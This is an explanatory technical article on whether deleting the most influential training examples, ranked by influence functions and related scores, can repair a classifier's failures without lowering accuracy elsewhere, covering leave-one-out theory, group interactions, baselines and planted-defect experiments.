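# Can deleting the most influential training examples repair a model's failures without harming its accuracy elsewhere?

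## What it means to repair a model by deleting training examples

A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples, which are inputs such as photographs or emails, each paired with a label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the average loss over those examples is low. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The trained model still makes mistakes on new inputs, and some of them come from the training data. Labels can be wrong, images can be corrupt, and a group that matters when the model is used may have very few examples. To repair a model by deletion, engineers collect inputs on which it fails, estimate which training examples contributed most to the failures, delete those examples and train the model again.

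The statistics behind this date from the 1970s and 1980s, when Dennis Cook and others developed ways to measure how much a single observation changes a fitted regression, on datasets as small as 24 points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the method to modern machine learning. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) built a repair procedure on the same idea, and the worked example below uses its set-up.

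### A classifier that confuses 1 and 7

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 small greyscale images for training and 10,000 for testing. Tanno and colleagues took 3,000 of the training images and randomly swapped labels between digits that look alike, so that some images of a 1 were labelled 7. They then trained a small convolutional network (a type of neural network suited to images) on this data.

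The network misclassifies some test images, mostly in the digits with swapped labels. These images form the failure set, and the test images it classifies correctly form the remaining set. The researchers split the failure set in half and use one half, the query failures, to rank the 3,000 training images. Each training image gets an influence score, which estimates how the loss on the query failures would change without that image. The other half, the held-out failures, is not used in the ranking. The researchers delete the training images ranked most harmful, continue training the network on the training images that are left, and measure accuracy on the held-out failures and on the remaining set. They repeat this with more and more images deleted from the top of the ranking, which gives an accuracy curve for each set.

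The network never trains on the query failures. No one has to specify beforehand what is wrong with the data, because the ranking depends only on each image's estimated effect. An image can rank high because of its label, its pixels, or some less obvious relation to the rest of the data.

### The two-part test

A repair succeeds if accuracy rises on the held-out failures and holds steady on the remaining set. By definition, the original model scores 0% on the failure set and 100% on the remaining set, so accuracy can only rise on the first and fall on the second. Small losses on the remaining set matter because that set is usually much larger. Suppose a model is right on 95% of test inputs. Fixing half of its failures adds 2.5 percentage points to overall accuracy, but losing about 2.6% of the remaining set cancels that gain.

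Holding back half of the failures tests whether a repair works beyond the cases used for the ranking, but not whether it causes damage elsewhere. Qi and Wang (2026) give an example of such damage in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, though their repair trains on failures and deletes nothing. They collected yes/no image questions that a vision-language model had answered wrongly, and trained the model on corrected answers. The repaired model correctly answered 88.9% of the held-out failures involving negation ("is there no toaster...?"). But on negation questions chosen regardless of whether the original model had failed them, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.7%.

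The failure set needs checking too. Qi and Wang audited 100 of the failures they had collected and found that 45 were clear errors by the model, 37 had the wrong stored label, and 18 were ambiguous. Wrong labels matter even more for deletion than for most repairs, because if the model was right and the test label wrong, the training examples that taught the right answer will appear harmful. A steady average on the remaining set can also hide losses in a small subgroup, so some experiments report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

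### Leave-one-out influence and its approximation

The definition underneath most influence scores is a comparison between two training runs. Train on all $n$ examples and call the resulting parameters $\hat\theta$. Delete one example $z$, train again, and call the new parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$. The leave-one-out influence of $z$ on the query failures $F$ is the change in their loss:

$$\text{LOO}(z) = L(F, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(F, \hat\theta)$$

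A negative value means that removing $z$ lowers the loss on the failures, so $z$ is a harmful example. Computing this value for every MNIST image in the worked case would take 3,000 extra training runs, and doing the same for a large model is infeasible.

Koh and Liang replaced the second training run with calculus. They asked how the parameters would shift if $z$ counted very slightly more or less in training, and extrapolated from that tiny change to full removal. Written for removal, the influence function is

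$$\text{LOO}(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(F,\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, is the gradient of the loss on the training example $z$. It points in the direction that raises this loss fastest as the parameters change. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so removing $z$ leaves a net push on the parameters of $1/n$ times its gradient. This push is close to zero if the model already fits $z$ well, and large if $z$ is an outlier or mislabelled.

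The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the push into a change in the parameters. The same push moves the parameters further in directions where the loss curves less, because the other examples constrain them less there.

The remaining term, the gradient on the failures $\nabla_\theta L(F,\hat\theta)$, converts the movement into a change in the failures' loss. If $F$ contains many failures, their gradients add up, so one calculation covers the whole set and the ranking stays practical to compute. Koh and Liang approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the failure gradient once, without building or inverting the Hessian, which would be far too large for a deep network. Each training example then requires one further gradient and a dot product.

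The Hessian also changes which examples are scored as harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell 1s from 7s and scored the training images against one test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, but when it was included, many of the images scored as harmful were labelled 7. These 7s were so unlike the test image, by the fitted model's measure of similarity, that training on them made the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

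A harmful training example can be correctly labelled. In another experiment, Koh and Liang took a dataset of diabetic patients, used to predict readmission to hospital, and removed 20 of the 24 children under ten. None of the 20 had been readmitted, but three of the remaining four had, and the model trained on this data misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining children's training records scored as 30 to 40 times as influential as any others, and the three readmitted children's records scored as harmful. Those three records were correctly labelled, but the model failed because the other 20 were missing, and deleting examples could not restore them.

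The meaning of an influence score's sign depends on the convention used. Koh and Liang score the effect on loss of giving an example more weight, so a positive score marks the example as harmful, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scores the effect of removing an example, so a positive score marks it as helpful. Anyone who confuses the two conventions will delete helpful examples instead of harmful ones.

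Koh and Liang tested the approximation on logistic regression with all ten digits, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones for the 500 training images with the largest scores. For a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, the correlation over the top 100 was 0.86. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. The standard remedy, damping, adds a small constant along the Hessian's diagonal. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, such remedies move the score away from the leave-one-out effect it should estimate.

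### Three uses of "most influential"

The phrase "most influential training examples" has different meanings in different papers, and deleting the top-ranked examples has a different effect under each meaning.

Repairing a failure means deleting the training examples that contributed most to it. Researchers who test attribution methods often delete from the opposite end of the same ranking, removing the examples most helpful to a given prediction. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) took 100 test examples that a classifier got right, deleted the training examples that most supported each one, retrained, and counted how many predictions became wrong. Success in that test is decent evidence that the scores reflect real influence. It is weaker evidence that deletion can repair failures, because removing the examples behind a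 wrong prediction helps only if the remaining data support the right answer.

The terminology for positive and negative influence is confusing because it varies. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists "helpful and harmful", "proponents and opponents" and "excitatory and inhibitory" as names for the same distinction. Ranking examples by the absolute size of their influence mixes both kinds at the top.

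Other work uses "most influential" to mean most important to the model overall, rather than to a particular failure. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) ranks training examples this way and deletes the top 2% to 10%. Accuracy falls, as expected. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it drops to 84.3% after the largest deletion and retraining. Another variant scores each example by its effect on its own loss. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the spam labels in a collection of emails and found the flipped labels sooner with this score than by checking the emails with the highest training loss. The score doesn't use test failures, so it is a tool for cleaning data in general.

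Under any of these readings, a high score predicts the effect of retraining, and the example need not resemble the case it influences. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

### Getting the examples out of the model

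There are several ways to remove the effect of the examples chosen for deletion. One is to retrain from scratch, starting from new random parameters and using only the remaining data. This comes closest to the leave-one-out definition, and the deleted examples have no effect on the new model. But Tanno and colleagues point out that the new model may differ drastically from the old one for reasons unrelated to the deletion, and may lose good properties that nobody meant to change. The ranking used to choose the examples also measured their influence on the old model, not the new one.

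Fine-tuning on the reduced data continues training from the original parameters without the deleted examples. This keeps the repaired model close to the one that failed, and Tanno and colleagues use it as their standard for judging methods that need less computation. It gives a weaker guarantee of removal, since the deleted examples helped determine the original parameters. Koh and Liang also used continued training to measure the 0.86 correlation above, removing each image and training that network further from its existing parameters.

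Approximate deletion skips training on the remaining data. The simplest version, a Newton update, uses the influence formula to estimate how deleting the whole set would change the parameters, then applies that change in one step. Tanno and colleagues adapt a second version from elastic weight consolidation, a technique for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones. Their version raises the loss on the deleted examples step by step while penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for the original training data. Both versions save time, but a poor result from either is hard to interpret because the influence ranking may have been wrong or the deletion incomplete.

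### Why a repair needs two comparisons

Suppose the deletions in the worked case fix 30% of the held-out failures. That result means little unless we know what percentage would have been fixed by deleting the same number of images at random.

Part of the reason is that training is random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, because different starting parameters and a different order of examples give a different model from identical data. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) measured disagreement between runs on standard image datasets and found more of it among misclassified examples than among correctly classified ones. A failure set consists entirely of one run's errors, some of which occurred by chance. A second run will correct those errors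 regardless of which examples are deleted.

Even untargeted changes to the training data can fix many of a model's errors and introduce many new ones. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of classifiers on different random resamples of the same chemistry data. Across nine datasets, accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average within a pair, yet the two models disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. On one two-class dataset, average accuracy was 77.9% and disagreement was 16.1%. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so about 8% of test cases go from wrong to right between two runs, and about 8% go from right to wrong. The second model therefore fixes more than a third of the first model's errors and loses a tenth of its correct answers, without any targeting. Resampling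 disturbs the data more than a typical deletion does, so the baseline for judging most repairs should be lower than these figures, but above zero.

Random removal also accounts for the shrinking dataset, because the baseline deletes the same number of examples. The effect of the ranking is the difference between the two results, measured on both the held-out failures and the remaining set and averaged over several training runs. The effect of deleting a single example is hard to measure even with averaging. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of deleting 50 text sequences one at a time. The influence scores are also unstable. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from three common methods change when the training data are merely shuffled. Repair experiments therefore delete hundreds or thousands of examples at once, which makes the effects easier to see.

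The noise-removal reference measures how much of the failure comes from wrong labels. Researchers delete exactly the examples they know to be mislabelled and retrain the model. If influence-ranked deletion does worse than this reference, the ranking has probably missed bad labels or removed good data. If it does as well, it may only have found the bad labels. Tanno and colleagues report cases in which it does better, which suggests that correctly labelled examples also contributed to the failures. The comparison requires knowing which labels are wrong, and in most experiments researchers know this because they planted the errors themselves.

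## What theory predicts when a set of examples is deleted

An influence score predicts how deleting one training example will change the model's behavior on the query failures. A repair involves hundreds of deletions, and it fails if accuracy drops elsewhere. To predict its outcome, an engineer also needs to know how each deletion affects other inputs, and whether the combined effect of many deletions is the sum of their individual effects.

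### One influence score per group

*What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (Nahin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single influence score with an influence vector. The method divides the inputs used for scoring into groups, which in this paper are the classes of a classification problem, and scores each training example against every group separately. Each entry of the vector comes from Koh and Liang's removal formula, with one group in place of the query failures. An entry is positive if the training example helps that group and negative if it harms it. Extra groups add little computation because the gradients of the training examples can be reused.

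A repair affects two groups of inputs, those the model fails on and all the others. Each training example has one score for each group, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. If both scores are negative, the example is jointly harmful, and deleting it should help both groups. If both are positive, it is jointly helpful, and deleting it should hurt both. If the signs differ, the example lies in one of the trade-off regions, where deleting it helps one group and hurts the other.

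A model is on the Pareto frontier when no change to the training data would help one group without harming another. If a training example harms every group, the model is not on the frontier, because deleting that example would help them all.

Suppose an engineer can delete two of three training examples, a, b and c. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each deletion. "Everything else" means fresh test inputs of other kinds. It does not include the remaining set, where accuracy can only fall.

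| Deleted | Inputs that fail | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| a | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| b | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| c | +0.2 | 0 |
| b and a | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| a and c | +0.6 | +0.1 |

If the engineer ranks the examples only by their effect on the failing inputs, b and a rank highest. Deleting them raises accuracy on those inputs by 0.9 points but lowers it on all other inputs by 0.2. Deleting a and c raises accuracy on the failing inputs by only 0.6 points, but also raises it on the others by 0.1. If the failing kind makes up 5% of all inputs, deleting b and a lowers overall accuracy by 0.145 points (0.05 × 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.2), while deleting a and c raises it by 0.125 (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1).

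Example b could still be worth deleting along with a different example. Suppose that deleting a fourth example, d, changes accuracy by (−0.1, +0.4). Both b and d lie in trade-off regions, but deleting them together gives (+0.4, +0.1), which is a Pareto improvement. A model can therefore fall short of the frontier even when no single example is jointly harmful.

Nahin and colleagues conclude that the model has reached the frontier when all the points lie close to the line $y = -x$, where each example helps one group as much as it harms the other. The same conclusion holds for any downward-sloping line through the origin, because all the examples then trade off the two groups at the same rate, so no combination of them can help both.

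This condition assumes that examples can gain weight in training as well as lose it. If an engineer can only delete examples, the possible improvements run out sooner. Suppose the only candidates are b and an example e, whose deletion gives (−0.4, +0.1). No mixture of the two deletions helps both groups. But adding weight reverses the signs of the deletion effects, so by the same arithmetic, counting e twice and b one and a half times in training gives (+0.15, +0.05). Nahin and colleagues use their vectors to reweight examples in this way.

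Some examples will look harmful in any dataset. If we ignore regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), the training gradients sum to zero at the end of training, so the examples' influence scores on any one group also sum to zero. Unless every score is zero, some must be negative, meaning harmful. A harmful score is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the example itself.

### Testing the vectors

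Nahin and colleagues first tried the vectors on two artificial datasets, using logistic regression. One dataset has 300 blue and 300 orange points that a straight line can separate. They flipped the labels of 50 blue points and 20 orange ones. The flipped points scored as harmful to both classes, while most of the correctly labelled points helped one class and harmed the other. The researchers then repeatedly deleted the points that harmed both classes, refitted the model and scored the remaining points. The flipped points farthest from the boundary between the classes were deleted first, since they had the largest effect on it. All 70 flipped points were gone after three rounds, and accuracy rose in each round.

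The other dataset has 350 correctly labelled points of each colour, but no straight line separates the colours. Logistic regression can only draw a straight line, so it always gets some points wrong. Here the influence vectors fell roughly along a downward-sloping line. A plausible reason is that training minimises the total loss over both classes. If the scoring inputs resemble the training data, their total loss is near its minimum too, so one class can improve only about as much as the other worsens.

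The points with the largest scores lay near the boundary, and the straight line misclassified some of them. An engineer who ranked the training data by its influence on one class's failures would still get a list of "harmful" examples. Deleting them would move the line, reducing errors in that class but adding errors in the other. These failures occur because the model is too simple for the data, which a ranking based on one class's failures does not show.

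Nahin and colleagues also tested the scores by retraining on real data. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, they deleted the top 10% of examples that scored as harmful to that class and retrained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. Accuracy on the target class rose, and results for the other nine classes were mixed. Deleting the top 10% of helpful examples instead lowered accuracy on the target class, so the smaller dataset alone does not explain the gains.

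The researchers then compared the summed influence of the deleted examples with the actual change in accuracy, for every combination of deletion and class. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two quantities rank the same cases, was above 0.8. They found similar patterns on a second photo dataset and two text datasets. The vectors are therefore useful for predicting side effects. The side effects occurred because the researchers chose which examples to delete using only one entry of each vector and ignored the other nine.

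Their check for whether the CIFAR-10 model had reached its frontier is less convincing. With ten classes, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with nine dimensions. They found that the direction in which the vectors vary most accounts for over 20% of the variation, and concluded that the vectors do not lie on a hyperplane. But points on a hyperplane can also vary a lot in one direction. The relevant figure is the variation in the direction where the vectors vary least, which would be close to zero if they lay on a hyperplane.

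Deleting correctly labelled examples can improve some results and worsen others just by changing the class balance. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied a dataset of sentences about whether a chemical causes a disease. The labels came from heuristic rules, each of which gave only positive or only negative labels. The influence of a rule's examples depended on how many there were, but not on how often the rule was right. Koh and colleagues attribute this at least partly to class balance, since deleting a large block of positive examples improves results on negative test cases and worsens them on positive ones. The same could happen in a repair. If most of the failures belong to one class, deleting good examples of the rival class will fix some of them by making the model more likely to predict the failing class.

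### Why the top K examples need not be the best K

The sums in the table assume that the effect of deleting two examples is the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. That assumption can fail completely. Suppose a classifier labels an input by a majority vote among the three nearest training examples, and that, of the five nearest to some test input, the closest three have the wrong label and the next two have the right one. Deleting any one of the three mislabeled examples leaves the prediction wrong, but deleting any two of them corrects it.

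All three neighbours vote for the wrong label. If an engineer deletes any one of them, the fourth example joins the vote, and the wrong label still wins by two to one. Deleting any two of them, which can be done in three ways, fixes the error because both examples with the right label then enter the vote and win by two to one. But since no single deletion changes the prediction, every training example has a leave-one-out influence of exactly zero on it, and all the examples tie in a ranking by influence.

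Checking every possible set isn't practical, because there are about $10^{28}$ ways to choose 10 images from the 3,000 in the MNIST case. The usual shortcut is to score each example individually and take the K with the highest scores. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, study this shortcut in linear regression, where exact formulas exist for the effect of any deletion. They prove that the shortcut can fail in several ways.

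The influence function can misjudge even a single deletion. For a prediction from a linear regression, the exact effect of deleting example $i$ is

$$\text{exact effect} = \frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1-h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example's label affects its own fitted value. Examples with unusual inputs have high leverage. At a leverage of 0.05 the estimate is only about 5% too low, but at 0.8 the true effect is five times the estimate. A ranking by influence estimates can therefore place an outlier far too low, even if the estimates for most examples are nearly perfect.

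Correcting for leverage doesn't solve the problem, because examples interact. One kind of interaction is what Hu and colleagues call amplification. If the data contain $c$ identical copies of an example, each with leverage $h$, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

If two copies of an example each have a leverage of 0.4, deleting both has 6 times the effect of deleting one, and three times the effect predicted by adding the two single deletions. This is because either copy alone keeps the fitted line almost in place, much as the remaining wrong neighbours still decide the vote. Hu and colleagues expect clusters of similar examples to behave in the same way. A batch of near-identical photographs with the same wrong label could therefore do serious damage even though each photograph gets a low score.

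The opposite interaction is cancellation. Deleting the most harmful example moves the fitted line, and an example that harmed the old fit may help the new one. Hu and colleagues construct a dataset in which deleting the two examples with the largest individual effects works less well than deleting only the top one.

One remedy is to delete examples one at a time, refitting the model and rescoring the remaining examples before choosing the next. Hu and colleagues prove that this adaptive procedure finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if the most influential single example belongs to that pair. They also compared it with one-pass ranking on real data, using linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. In the classification experiments, they tried to raise the model's confidence in the correct class of a test example, as a repair must. The adaptively chosen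 sets had a larger average effect than the one-pass sets at every set size.

The adaptive procedure can't undo a bad first choice, though, and it misses clusters whose members have little effect individually. In the three-neighbour vote, it fails at the first step. It also takes a lot of computation. For the neural network, Hu and colleagues averaged the effects over five trained models, so choosing a set of 50 would take 250 training runs without the shortcuts they adopted. Deleting a batch between rounds takes less computation, and Nahin and colleagues cleared all 70 flipped labels in three rounds this way.

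For a few simple statistics, an algorithm can find the exact most influential set. *Finding Most Influential Sets*, by Konrad and Kuschnig, gives one for the estimated average treatment effect in a randomised experiment. It repeats a top-K selection with adjusted scores, and it requires the effect of a deletion to be a ratio of two linear expressions. The loss of a neural network does not have that form.

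More elaborate scores for each example don't solve the problem in general either. Data Shapley averages an example's contribution over many possible training subsets, so its scores reflect some interactions between examples. Even so, *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang et al., 2024) shows that choosing data by these scores can be no better than choosing at random. The paper also identifies a special case where the method does select the best data, which is when performance rises with a sum of values, one for each example.

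Even the true most influential set may contain nothing defective, since some set has the largest effect in any dataset. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) derives how large that effect should be in linear regression under ordinary sampling variation, so that an analyst can tell when it is excessive. In a repair, the held-out failures and the random-removal baseline guard against mistaking a large effect for evidence of a defect.

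### How well the sums predict real deletions

Proofs that a method can fail don't show how often it does. Koh and colleagues measured this for logistic regression on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital readmissions and MNIST digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random, some contained similar examples, and some contained examples that all strongly influenced the same test input. They deleted each group, retrained the model, and compared the result with the summed influence of the group's examples.

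The summed influences ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. They predicted the size of the effects much less accurately, usually underestimating it. Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why the rankings were so good. On artificial data, they constructed groups for which the summed influence had the opposite sign from a more accurate estimate.

The tendency to underestimate held when deleting a group raised the test loss, but not when it lowered the loss. Repair aims to lower the loss, so an engineer who sums the scores of the most harmful examples can't assume the improvement will be at least as large as the total.

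For neural networks, even the rankings can be unreliable. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) built groups of similar examples and retrained from scratch without each group, using six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9. The correlation between summed influence and the actual change in test loss was strong on MNIST but close to zero in the hardest cases.

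Heo and colleagues improve the estimate by adding a term for every pair of examples in the deleted set $S$:

$$\text{effect of deleting } S \approx \sum_{i \in S} \text{influence}_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} \kappa(i,j), \qquad \kappa(i,j) = u_i^{\top} H_f\, u_j$$

The vector $u_i$ estimates how deleting example $i$ shifts the parameters, up to a factor of $1/n$, and $H_f$ measures the curvature of the loss on the test inputs. The pair term $\kappa(i,j)$ is positive when the two deletions push the model in similar directions on those test inputs. When it is positive, the loss after deletion is higher than the simple sum predicts, so the second deletion helps less than the first.

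Heo and colleagues show that in logistic regression, the pair term for two similar inputs is positive if their labels match and negative if they don't. With the pair terms included, the estimate had the highest correlation with retraining in all six settings, and in one the correlation rose by 0.67.

Hu and colleagues find that deleting duplicates does more than the sum predicts, while Heo and colleagues find that it brings less benefit. These findings are compatible because they reflect two separate effects. Deleting duplicates moves the parameters further than the sum predicts, because nothing is left to hold them in place. But each further movement lowers the loss by less, because the loss on a prediction flattens out as the prediction becomes right. Hu and colleagues' proofs concern a predicted value that changes in strict proportion to the parameters, so only the first effect appears.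 Heo and colleagues add up the parameter shifts, so their formula captures only the second. A real repair involves both effects, and theory alone doesn't settle which is larger. The exception that Koh and colleagues observed fits this account, because the two effects oppose each other only when the loss is falling.

Ignoring interactions also produces unbalanced selections. Heo and colleagues used influence scores to choose a training set from a pool of 5,000 images. When the selection was small, the images with the best individual scores came from only a few classes, and a network trained on them did worse than one trained on a random selection. Individual scores also did worse than random selection in choosing examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. Average performance over seven tasks was 57.3 with individual scores, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the pair terms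 included. These experiments involved adding data, but the highest-ranked examples on a deletion list could be just as concentrated, and deleting them would then leave one or two classes with fewer examples.

A sum can also hide opposing effects within a group. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a total near zero may come from many weak effects or from strong ones that cancel. They drew 100 random groups, each containing 10% of the MNIST training images, and split each group into two clusters according to how the images affect the model. They then calculated each cluster's influence on each of the ten digits. In one group, the two clusters had opposite effects on several digits, but across all 100 groups, their effects were typically unrelated.

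For three different models, the sum of a group's scores tended to be less accurate when those scores varied more. Choi and colleagues improved the estimates by giving each cluster within a group its own weight. On a set of dog and fish photographs with 30% of the data removed, the separate weights explained 94.5% of the variation in the effects, compared with 89.1% for a single weight. They measured those effects with an optimisation that removes the group's contribution while penalising changes to the original model's outputs and parameters, which resembles fine-tuning more than retraining from scratch.

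In a repair, the engineer chooses the deleted examples because they all push the query failures in the same direction, but their effects on everything else can conflict. A predicted change of zero on the remaining set might consist of gains for some classes and equal losses for others, which is another reason to score each group separately.

Researchers commonly assess attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well the summed scores of the examples in random training subsets predict the behaviour of models trained on those subsets. This test favours additive scores, and Hu and colleagues ask whether a high result shows a better method or just a closer fit to the assumption that effects add up. Random subsets also rarely contain a whole cluster of similar examples, but the top of an influence ranking easily can, so a method may do well on this test and still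 choose a poor set to delete.

### What the ranking measures

Even if scores were exact and effects were additive, there would be more than one way to rank the training examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an influence score is defined only once researchers have chosen the behaviour to score (such as the loss on a test image), the intervention (such as deleting an example or giving it more weight), and the training that follows. Two methods may therefore disagree because they estimate different quantities, even if both are accurate.

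Li and colleagues used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, to separate this from approximation error. The regularised loss has a single minimum, so they could calculate the effects precisely. They trained on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of them by influence on each of 1,000 test images, changing one choice at a time.

The table compares the resulting rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column gives the percentage of examples in the top 5% of one ranking that are also in the top 5% of the other, which would be about 5% by chance.

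| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Top-5% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour | Loss and correct-class logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and slight upweighting | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and heavy upweighting | 0.771 | 59% |
| Training | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
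| Training | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 38% |

A logit is the raw score a model gives a class before converting the scores to probabilities. A rise in the correct class's logit doesn't reliably mean that the prediction improves, because another class's logit may rise by more. The loss and the logit agreed on whether an example's influence was positive or negative in only 57% of cases, little better than chance. For a single test image, the soft margin always rises as the loss falls, so the two give the same ranking.

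The hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is the natural quantity for a repair because a failure becomes a correct prediction exactly when this margin becomes positive. The loss, however, can fall a lot while the prediction stays wrong. Raising the model's probability for the correct class from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69 without correcting the prediction, while a rise from 45% to 55% corrects it but lowers the loss by only 0.20. A sum of the loss over all the query failures can therefore give more weight to failures that are far from being fixed than to those that are close. On FashionMNIST, the rankings by margin and by loss shared most of their top examples, so the choice might make little difference to a deletion list there.

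Deleting an example is the opposite of giving it more weight, so the two should produce similar rankings after a change of sign. The rankings were similar when the extra weight was tiny, but became less so as the weight grew, because a heavily weighted example changes the model in ways that deleting it would not reverse.

The rankings differed most when the scores assumed different amounts of training. A score that uses the inverse Hessian predicts where the parameters would settle if training continued to a new minimum, while a one-step score predicts the result of a single small update. Over all 1,000 candidates the two rankings were almost unrelated (tau = 0.043), but their top 5% overlapped far more than chance would produce. Because a deletion list uses only the top of the ranking, tau overstates the practical disagreement, though more than half of the list would still change.

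Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found much the same for behaviour and training. The result for the intervention was worse, with a tau close to zero between removal and upweighting. Numerical noise may account for part of this, because deleting a single example has such a small effect on a neural network. In practical tests with mislabelled photographs and with backdoors in language models, the best behaviour to score also depended on the attribution method.

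Approximation error is a further problem. With the three choices held fixed, Li and colleagues found that the inverse-Hessian ranking agreed less with the exact one as the change in an example's weight grew. Deleting hundreds of examples at once is a much larger change than the tiny reweighting the formula starts from.

How the model is retrained after deletion also affects how to judge a failed repair. A short fine-tuning run may stop well before the new minimum that the inverse-Hessian formula approximates, and retraining a neural network from scratch may end at a different minimum. If deleting the top-ranked examples repairs the failure no better than removing random ones, the ranking may have picked the wrong examples, or it may have been right for a kind of retraining that wasn't used.

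## Experiments with planted defects in digit and photo classifiers

Tanno and colleagues tested whether deletion repairs real networks by deliberately damaging training data and then trying to undo the effects. They knew which examples were defective, so they could check whether a ranking identified them.

They also designed a new ranking method that reverses the usual calculation. It trains a copy of the network on the right answers to the query failures, then measures which training examples the copy has become worse at.

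### Ranking by learning the failures first

Suppose a training image of a 1 is mislabeled as a 7. If the network mistakes some test 1s for 7s, training it on the right answers to those test images will also lower the probability it assigns to the label 7 for this training image. The size of the drop measures how strongly the label conflicts with those right answers.

The reversal follows from Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the query failures with their correct labels, and $C$ a set of training examples that an engineer might delete. The aim is to find the set whose deletion most increases the log-probability of the correct labels:

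$$r(C) = \log p(F \mid D \setminus C) - \log p(F \mid D)$$

In the Bayesian view, training yields a distribution over parameter settings, $p(\theta \mid D)$, instead of a single setting. Each training example contributes one factor to this distribution, namely the probability that the parameters $\theta$ give to its label. Deleting $C$ therefore amounts to dividing by $p(C \mid \theta)$, and the gain becomes

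$$r(C) = \log \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid D, F)}\left[\frac{1}{p(C \mid \theta)}\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid D)}\left[\frac{1}{p(C \mid \theta)}\right]$$

The first average is over models that have also learned the failures, and the second is over models that have not. Neither average requires training without $C$, so one update on the failures is enough to evaluate every candidate set. The gain is large when learning the failures makes the labels in $C$ improbable under the model.

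There are still far too many sets to check, so Tanno and colleagues keep only the first-order term of the expression. This term splits into one score per example, and they take the K examples with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues showed that this shortcut can fail when examples interact.

A neural network's full parameter distribution is out of reach too, so the method works with single settings: the original parameters $\hat\theta$ and the updated parameters $\hat\theta_{+F}$. It finds the updated ones with elastic weight consolidation, by maximising

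$$\log p(F \mid \theta) - \frac{n}{2}\,(\theta - \hat\theta)^{\top} G\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The first term rises as the copy gets the failures right. The second penalises movement away from the original parameters, weighted by the Fisher information matrix $G$, which measures how much changing each parameter affects the network's fit to the $n$ training examples. (To save memory, the researchers keep only the diagonal of $G$, one number per parameter.) The penalty is therefore larger for parameters that matter more to the original fit. Without it, the copy could correct the failures by losing much of what the original network had learned, and sound training examples would then look harmful.

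The score of a training example $z$ is the fall in its log-likelihood between the two networks:

$$s(z) = \log p(z \mid \hat\theta) - \log p(z \mid \hat\theta_{+F})$$

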